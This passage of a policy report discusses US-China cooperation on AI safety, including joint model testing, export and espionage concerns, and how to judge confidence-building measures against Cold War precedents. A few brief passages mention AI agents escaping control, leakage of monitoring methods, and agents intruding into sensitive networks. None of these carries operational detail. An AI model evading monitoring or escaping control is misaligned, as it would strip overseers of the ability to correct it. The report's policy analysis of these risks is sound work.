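Government institutes have gone further than the conferences, but only among friendly countries. The American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. That November, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of AI safety institutes, which has since run joint tests on publicly available models and on AI agents. China is not a member. Its nearest equivalent to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of research bodies launched in 2025 that presents itself as their counterpart. The association hosted the first main session on AI safety at that year's World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

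Joint testing matters because two honest laboratories can get different results from the same model. Suppose each runs 200 independent attempts at comparable tasks, and one reports a 40% success rate and the other 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time, so the laboratories probably used different methods. They may have translated the questions differently, or one may have given the model more time. If an American institute and a Chinese one discovered such a gap during a crisis, each might accuse the other of hiding something. They could find and explain it much more calmly in advance by jointly testing a model whose weights anyone can download.

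No joint test between the American and Chinese governments had become public by early December 2026. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent hopes for would be a first step towards one.

### Choosing a subject

A good subject reduces a danger to both countries without helping either build a stronger model. The table lists some candidates.

| Subject | What both sides gain | What might leak | How to limit it |
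|---|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Results that mean the same in both countries | Ways of getting more out of a model | Practise on public models |
| Incident analysis | Knowledge of how agents escape control | Unrepaired flaws and monitoring methods | Study incidents only after repairs |
| Verification tools | Instruments that both would trust in an inspection | Ways to evade the instruments | Publish the designs and invite others to defeat them |
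| Repairing open-source software | Fewer ways into either country's networks | Flaws that a spy could use before the repair | Tell the maintainers first |
| Training models to follow human intentions | Fewer accidents | Better commercial and military models | Discuss only published work |

Sharing safety methods is the most disputed form of joint technical work. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements, partly to make it safer. Developers later used the same approach to turn language models into useful chatbots. An American official could reasonably fear that the next safety method would help Chinese companies just as much. But a poorly protected Chinese model can also endanger Americans. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model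 Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models. Helping its developer improve those refusals might be worth the risk, because this would add little to the model's capabilities.

Chinese officials have a different objection. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology, The Korea Times reported. Joint work that restrains only the weaker side would confirm that suspicion, which is one reason to include software repairs that protect both countries.

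Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two groups of experts to rate 12 possible subjects for government talks. Those who had taken part in official American dialogues with China gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software better than even odds of progress. Experts from unofficial (Track II) talks were more hopeful about almost every subject. The subjects with the best combination of feasibility and value included AI help for makers of chemical or biological weapons, and threats from non-state groups. The former negotiators' caution deserves some weight because they had watched earlier talks fail, but they may underestimate the chance of progress on a subject that has changed since they left office.

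A joint experiment modelled on the one in 1988 would be a good way to test verification tools. Each government could run an agreed training job on one rack of chips, with both sides' sensors attached. Both sides would estimate the compute used before the host revealed the true figure. In a second round, the host could secretly add extra training to see whether the sensors detected it. The experiment could correct errors like the one about the rock under Semipalatinsk. For example, Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's data centre depend on how much computing Huawei's chips do per megawatt. Beijing may want to keep that figure secret, so the first trial could use older chips that both countries already understand.

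### Visas, export rules and spies

Governments can stop an exchange without formally banning it. In 1986, American officials said visiting Soviet scientists could inspect proposed station sites in Nevada only if they also watched a demonstration of the measuring method Washington preferred. The visitors refused, which delayed the American half of the project. A 2020 presidential order bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military-related institutions from entering the United States, and Chinese authorities have discouraged leading AI researchers from travelling there. Meeting in a third country, such as Singapore or Switzerland, avoids the American visa problem, but Chinese participants may still need permission to leave China.

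Under American export rules, explaining controlled technology to a Chinese citizen may count as an export to China, even if the conversation takes place in California. The rules generally exempt research that scientists intend to publish, which is another reason to begin with public models and published tests. The rules can also change during an exchange. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence hosted the IDAIS meeting of March 2024, and a year later the United States put it on a trade blacklist. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), public reporting that year indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on China's most advanced models, although laboratory leaders said the government hadn't pressed them to close their models.

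Spying is harder to separate from legitimate curiosity. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials defend the new AI talks partly because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials can read that argument too, and it may make them suspicious of exchanges. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. China called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Some of these companies would be natural partners for joint safety tests.

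Organisers can supply clean computers, keep visitors away from working laboratories and agree on the questions beforehand, but an expert can still learn something by watching which questions make a colleague hesitate. The scientists also need protection from their own governments. Wen Ho Lee's case frightened many Chinese-American researchers, and China's espionage law, broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security without defining them clearly. Written permission from both governments, listing the approved subjects, would give scientists evidence of authorisation to show investigators.

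### Getting findings to officials

Exchanges can influence a government only if it hears about them. Some Chinese scientists have good access to their country's leaders. Concordia AI reported that Zheng Nanning, who warned at the 2025 World AI Conference that self-improving AI might escape control, had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April. Access to the US government is less certain. Some Track II participants told NPR that the Trump administration was less engaged with their dialogues than previous administrations had been.

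Even a willing official may not know where to take a proposal. Asia Society found that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model testing, release decisions or AI diplomacy, and that authority in China is divided too. The participants could send the same short, jointly written note to a named official in each capital. It would be simpler still for officials to attend the meetings, as Soviet officials did in 1967 at one of the smaller American-Soviet meetings that grew out of Pugwash.

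### What links an AI exchange to a decision

Participants and observers have credited unofficial exchanges with several government decisions.

| Decision | Evidence for a link | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Official AI talks in Geneva, May 2024 | MacCarthy and Schonander say the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue helped lay the groundwork | Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at their summit in November 2023 |
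| Pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Shanahan says only years of quiet dialogue made it possible | Washington had already made the commitment itself and publicly urged China to match it |
| Xi's warning about loss of control over AI, July 2026 | Chinese scientists had raised the danger for years, including at IDAIS | AI agents had become more capable, and Chinese experts had other ways to reach him |

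The nuclear pledge is the strongest of these. Shanahan took part in Track II talks on military AI, and their subject closely matches the wording the leaders adopted. But he had reason to value his own work, and no Chinese official is known to have confirmed his account.

The link to the Geneva talks is weaker. MacCarthy is affiliated with Brookings, and the article describes the meeting as focused on military uses. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) traces the talks to the leaders' summit and reports a National Security Council spokesperson's statement that the two governments had discussed AI safety and risk management. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) claims more broadly that statements from the scientists' meetings "have informed" later official negotiations, which could mean anything from leading to a new policy to being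 included in a delegate's papers.

Xi's warning is also hard to interpret. DigiChina's *Forum* calls it his first known mention of losing control specifically over AI, but cautions that he may not have meant the same thing as safety researchers do. Party theorists also use "human control" to mean preserving people's judgement and power.

Better evidence comes from outside AI. After China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used Track II meetings to suggest how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that they took the ideas back into formal channels and negotiated from there. Biden and Xi restored the talks in 2023. Beran saw from inside the government how it used the dialogue, and no official has yet publicly given such an account of an exchange on AI.

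## Judging whether a measure has worked

Sarah Beran could explain how American officials used unofficial talks with China because she was one of those officials. Most measures have no such witness. A government deciding whether to keep a hotline or a yearly form may know little more than that it exists and what it costs. It can get a clearer answer by checking for four levels of success:

- Both sides carry out the measure. The forms arrive, the line works and the visits take place.
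- Someone uses it under strain, during an accident, a crisis or a bad year.
- It changes the rival's estimate of what the other side can do or intends to do.
- It changes the rival's behaviour, for example by leading it to postpone a new programme.

Evidence is much easier to find for the first level than for the others. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) examines how six international organisations carry out their measures against cyber conflict. In 2015 about 60% of OSCE states had named a contact for cyber incidents, and now all but one have. The OSCE tests these contacts twice a year. In some tests the contacts only have to send a confirmation within 24 hours, while in others states have 48 hours to work through an invented incident.

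The OSCE doesn't track how often states use the contacts in real incidents, so outsiders rely on what states choose to disclose. Kazakhstan has said that it asked another state for information during an incident, and the Czech Republic has said that it warned others about attacks on hospitals during the pandemic. The United Nations directory had contacts from about 120 states by mid-2025. In 2024, only 60% to 70% of its contacts answered test messages, although they had 48 hours to reply and just had to confirm receipt.

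Not every measure has to succeed at all four levels. Zagorski (2024) separates arrangements for reducing immediate risks, such as the Incidents at Sea agreement, from measures that provide verified transparency. Officials should judge a crisis line mainly by whether someone with authority answers, and a declaration mainly by whether it makes its readers' estimates more accurate. More accurate estimates won't always reassure those readers. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses "calibration" to mean that people's expectations of a technology match what it can actually do. By the same standard, a declaration that reveals an unexpectedly large programme has succeeded at the third level, even if its readers respond by speeding up.

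### Why the record is hard to read

Governments often adopt these measures when relations are already improving, which can make a useless measure look effective. In a hypothetical group of 100 pairs of rivals, relations are improving in 40 pairs, and each of these has a 10% chance of a serious crisis in the next decade. The other 60 pairs each have a 40% chance. If 30 of the improving pairs and 12 of the others adopt a measure that does nothing, about 19% of the pairs with the measure would have a crisis, compared with 35% of those without it.

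The bias can also run the other way. The University of Tübingen's *CBM Dataset Manual* argues that strategic rivals need such measures more than other states do and can therefore be expected to adopt more of them. A researcher who compared all pairs of states might then find the most measures where there was the most conflict, and wrongly conclude that the measures were harmful.

Avoided crises leave little trace. If two rivals have a serious crisis once every five years on average, and crises occur at random, they have a 37% chance of getting through any five years without one. Over 15 years that chance falls to 5%, but by then much else would have changed. Even a suspected near miss may stay uncertain. Historians still disagree about how far Soviet leaders mistook NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise for preparations to attack.

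An agreement's collapse is easy to document because it has a date and usually an announcement. HCSS's *Hard Times For Arms Control* (2022) describes a European system in which states had abandoned Open Skies and two major arms treaties, and the OSCE's confidence-building measures had become less important. But nobody can compile a similar list of the collisions and false alarms that these agreements prevented.

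### Whether the measures eased the Cold War or followed it

Desjardins (1996), in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, argued that enthusiasts had oversold these measures by underrating the obstacles to meaningful agreements and mostly ignoring the political and military consequences. In her view, the measures take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing security between states and produce far fewer substantial results. Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, notes another of her complaints, that regional specialists relabel too many ordinary state initiatives as confidence-building measures. Counting those initiatives would make the measures look more successful than they are.

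Others gave the measures more credit. The Canadian analyst James Macintosh wrote in 1993 that negotiations on them had been the main process that signalled the end of the Cold War to most Europeans. This doesn't show that the measures helped end it, because a negotiation can signal a change that has other causes. Darilek (1998) subtitled his chapter *East–West Confidence-Building* "Defusing the Cold War in Europe". He also stressed that very different states share problems such as insecure borders, which is a reason to think the European experience might be useful elsewhere.

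The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984, when relations were poor, and reached agreement only in September 1986, 18 months after Gorbachev came to power. This suggests that political change came first. However, the agreement committed the Soviet Union to accept inspections of military activities on its territory, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included far more intrusive ones. The earlier inspections may have made the later ones easier to accept, though Gorbachev might have agreed to them anyway.

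Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, found "little indication" that the European measures gave states confidence in one another's benign intent, and offers three explanations. Governments bargained competitively over the terms, so transparency was incomplete. They confused confidence with security, which drew attention to what a rival could do instead of what it intended. The rules were also too inflexible to keep up with technology that changed which threats seemed close.

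Part of this dispute is about what the measures were for. Hughes quotes a 1983 list of NATO objectives that included reducing Eastern countries' ability to maintain secrecy. NATO also wanted to make it hard for them to mount an effective attack while complying with the measures. Neither aim required anyone to trust Moscow. An army that must announce a large exercise 42 days ahead has to give up some surprise or visibly break the rule, so the Stockholm agreement could have worked as NATO intended even if Hughes is right about trust.

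A better test of cause is whether a measure keeps working when relations get worse, since one that only reflects good relations should soon stop. The Indian and Pakistani lists and the yearly naval meetings under the Incidents at Sea agreement survived bad periods, so they did not depend entirely on good relations. Open Skies and the Vienna Document held up less well in such periods.

Statistical research hasn't settled whether confidence-building measures work. The University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* covers 303 treaties and international organisations and pairs of rivals from 1945 to 2006. Its five-point scale rates how effective each measure should be, not how effective it was, so a researcher would have to combine it with separate data on conflict and deal with the biases described above. Because it counts treaties and organisations, it is also of little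 use for judging informal moves like those of 1991. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, a comparative study, leaves out confidence-building measures. There is even less evidence for AI. Horowitz thinks it is too early to assess empirically how AI affects strategic stability, and calls confidence-building measures useful but "not a panacea".

### How the historical measures rate

The ratings below are judgements based on public evidence.

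| Measure | Carried out | Used under strain | Changed the rival's estimate | Changed the rival's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's test suspension, 1963 | Yes | Little test | Unclear | Probably, for a few months |
| Bush and Gorbachev withdrawals, 1991 | Largely, by each side's own account | Yes, as the Soviet Union broke up | Unclear | Yes |
| Stockholm and Vienna notices | Well at first, then with large gaps | Yes, but Russia didn't answer in 2022 | Partly, in the late 1980s | Little sign |
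| Biological declarations | By about half of states | No | Little sign | No |
| Indian and Pakistani site lists | Yes, every year since 1992 | Yes | Little sign | Unclear |
| Open Skies | Yes, until the withdrawals | Partly, over Ukraine | Partly, for states without satellites | Little sign |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Yes | Yes in 1967, little in 1973 | Briefly, about American aircraft in 1967 | Slightly |
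| American–Chinese crisis lines | On paper | Poorly, with key calls refused | No | No |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes | Mostly | Unclear | Probably |
| Pugwash | Yes | Yes, the meetings continued | Perhaps, on missile defence | Disputed |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Yes | Little test | Yes, about measuring methods | Yes |

Evidence about changed estimates is the scarcest. The four measures with a certain or probable effect on behaviour date from 1963, 1972, 1988 and 1991. Each could provide something both governments already wanted: calmer relations, fewer deaths at sea, an agreed way of measuring explosions, or Soviet warheads under firm control. A government planning an AI measure should therefore identify what its rival wants from the measure before working out the details.

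### The UN experts' checklist, applied to an AI incident notice

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (2013) sets three tests for proposed measures for outer space. A measure should be clear, practical and proven; other parties should be able to confirm that a state is applying it; and it should reduce the causes of mistrust, misunderstanding and miscalculation. Experts from 15 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on these tests in July 2013.

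A checklist then lists the questions who, what, why, when and how, once for carrying out the measure and once for demonstrating it. Puscas reproduces the checklist as a possible guide for other fields. The table applies it to the proposal that Washington and Beijing warn each other when an AI agent enters a sensitive network.

| | Implementation | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Who should act? A permanent office in each capital, informed by developers | Who can confirm it? The office that receives the notice and the network's owner |
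| What | What should they do? Send a notice of the intrusion with times and internet addresses | What would show that they did? A dated notice that matches the victim's records |
| Why | What is the benefit? The victim can limit the damage and is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack | Do both sides understand why confirmation matters? They must accept that an unexplained silence will look hostile |
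| When | When should they act? Within 24 hours of the developer recognising the problem | When does the check take place? On arrival, and again at a yearly review |
| How | How should they act? In writing, in both languages, over a separate line | How does the check work? The victim compares the notice with its own logs and the network provider's |

Officials in Beijing could not check whether a developer in California had met the proposed deadline, because they can see when a notice arrived but not when the developer recognised the intrusion. The developer could wait a month and still claim to have reported on time. The two governments could add a second deadline that both can check, such as 14 days from the first intrusion in the victim's logs. A developer that missed it would have to explain whether it had been slow to notice or slow to report. In the case of the Australian portal, the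 second deadline would have passed 70 days before the government heard about the breach.

The proposal also fails the requirement that a measure be proven, since nobody has shown that it works between these two governments. A few joint rehearsals could show that the procedure is practical, but probably not that it reduces mistrust.

The checklist covers whether a state has carried out a measure, which is only the first level of success, but has no question about whether the measure changed anyone's mind. Officials could add a question about what the other government would do differently if it believed the message. After an incident notice, for example, it might hold back retaliation for 48 hours. If officials can't think of an answer, the measure may not be worth negotiating.

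### Signs that a secrecy spiral is slowing or quickening

Governments also need to watch the wider relationship, because a measure can work perfectly while secrecy grows elsewhere.

| What to watch | A sign of slowing | A sign of quickening | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication by laboratories | Developers explain more about their strongest models | Researchers who used to publish fall silent | Anyone |
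| Access rules | Governments and companies relax limits on visitors and customers | New bans, or private warnings against travel | Anyone for published rules, the people affected for private warnings |
| Completeness of declarations | Fewer blanks, and corrections that nobody had to request | "No change" while large new sites appear | The two governments, or the public if they release a summary |
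| Answer times on test calls | Steady even in tense weeks | Slow or missing replies when relations are bad | The two offices |
| Intelligence estimates | The range narrows, and its alarming end comes down | The alarming end rises without new evidence | The agencies, legislators with clearance and, decades later, historians |
| Stated reasons for new programmes | Officials cite a rival's disclosure when they cancel or delay one | Officials cite what the rival may be hiding | Anyone for public budgets, legislators with clearance for secret ones |

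Publication counts can mislead because a laboratory may publish more papers every year while revealing nothing about its best model. Analysts should therefore follow a fixed list of developers and record what each discloses with every major release.

Test calls give an early warning only if they are frequent. Suppose an office normally answers 95% of daily tests on time. In a month of 30 tests, it would miss five or more by chance less than 2% of the time, so five misses would be good reason to ask what had changed. Two tests a year, as in the OSCE and UN systems, can reveal an out-of-date telephone number but not a gradual loss of interest.

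The first four rows of the table measure secrecy and contact. Only intelligence estimates and the reasons behind new programmes can show the spiral itself. The reasons governments give publicly are weak evidence, since a ministry that wants money may exaggerate what a rival is hiding. Legislators with access to secret documents could ask intelligence agencies each year whether their estimate of the rival's AI programme had risen or fallen, and whether missing information was the main reason. They could publish the answers without revealing the estimate.

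The public signs in the second half of 2026 were mixed. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack and the agreement on an incident channel suggested that the secrecy spiral was slowing, while tighter American limits on chips and possible Chinese limits on model exports suggested the opposite. Nobody could yet use declarations or test calls as signs, because the two governments weren't known to be exchanging either.

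### When to repair a measure and when to stop

It is easy to miss that a measure has become an empty routine, because nobody has broken a rule. Hughes mentions complaints in 1989 that Soviet units used special names in exercises instead of their peacetime ones, which made it harder for observers to tell which troops were involved. A government filling in a form about its AI projects could do much the same by renaming them every six months. A measure can also lose its purpose without any bad faith. An OSCE glossary contains more than 2,000 national cybersecurity terms, but according to Pleil, the states are no longer pursuing the longer-term aim of agreeing on common definitions.

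Typical signs of an empty form are entries that stay the same while satellite images show new buildings, and answers that arrive on time but contain no new facts. After two such forms in a row, the side receiving them should ask one specific question. If the answer is no better, the two sides could cut the form down to the few lines they are willing to fill in properly. They should stop using the form if officials start citing empty ones as evidence that nothing has changed.

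Deception can look like carelessness, but careless mistakes should sometimes make a programme look larger and sometimes smaller. If both kinds are equally likely, six mistakes in a row that all make it look smaller would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Such a run still isn't proof of deception, because rushed officials probably leave things out more often than they invent them. The side reading the forms should ask for a private explanation after three or four such mistakes. Once it has solid evidence of a deliberate falsehood about something important, it should withdraw any concession that depends on the form. It can still accept later forms, since even a false one contains clues about what the rival wants to hide.

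A government using a measure for propaganda tends to announce its offer before the rival has read it, or to ask for something it knows the rival will refuse. The two sides can agree not to describe each other's answers in public. If one leaks selected answers anyway, the other should stop giving confidential answers and share only what it is willing to have published.

Spying is harder to define, because every useful disclosure tells the other side something. NATO openly wanted to reduce Eastern secrecy, so Soviet officers had some reason to see inspections as intelligence work. One warning sign is that a visitor's questions keep moving away from the agreed subject, for instance from the number of chips to the names of their suppliers. The host can then narrow the visitor's route or bring in inspectors from a third country. If a visitor copies or removes something outside the agreed list,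 the host should end that visit and suspend the programme until both sides agree on what happened. The crisis line should stay open during the suspension.

Governments also suspend measures to punish each other for something unrelated, as China did with military talks in 2022. They may threaten to cut contact before a trade negotiation, or answer test calls within minutes in quiet months and ignore them in tense ones. Suspending contact in return usually makes things worse, because each side then knows even less about the other. The side still willing to talk should keep sending notices and tests. But if two urgent messages in a row go unanswered, its planners should assume the line won't work in the next crisis. Governments can limit the damage by agreeing at the start that emergency notices will continue through any suspension, as Russia said its missile launch announcements would when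 it suspended its participation in New START.
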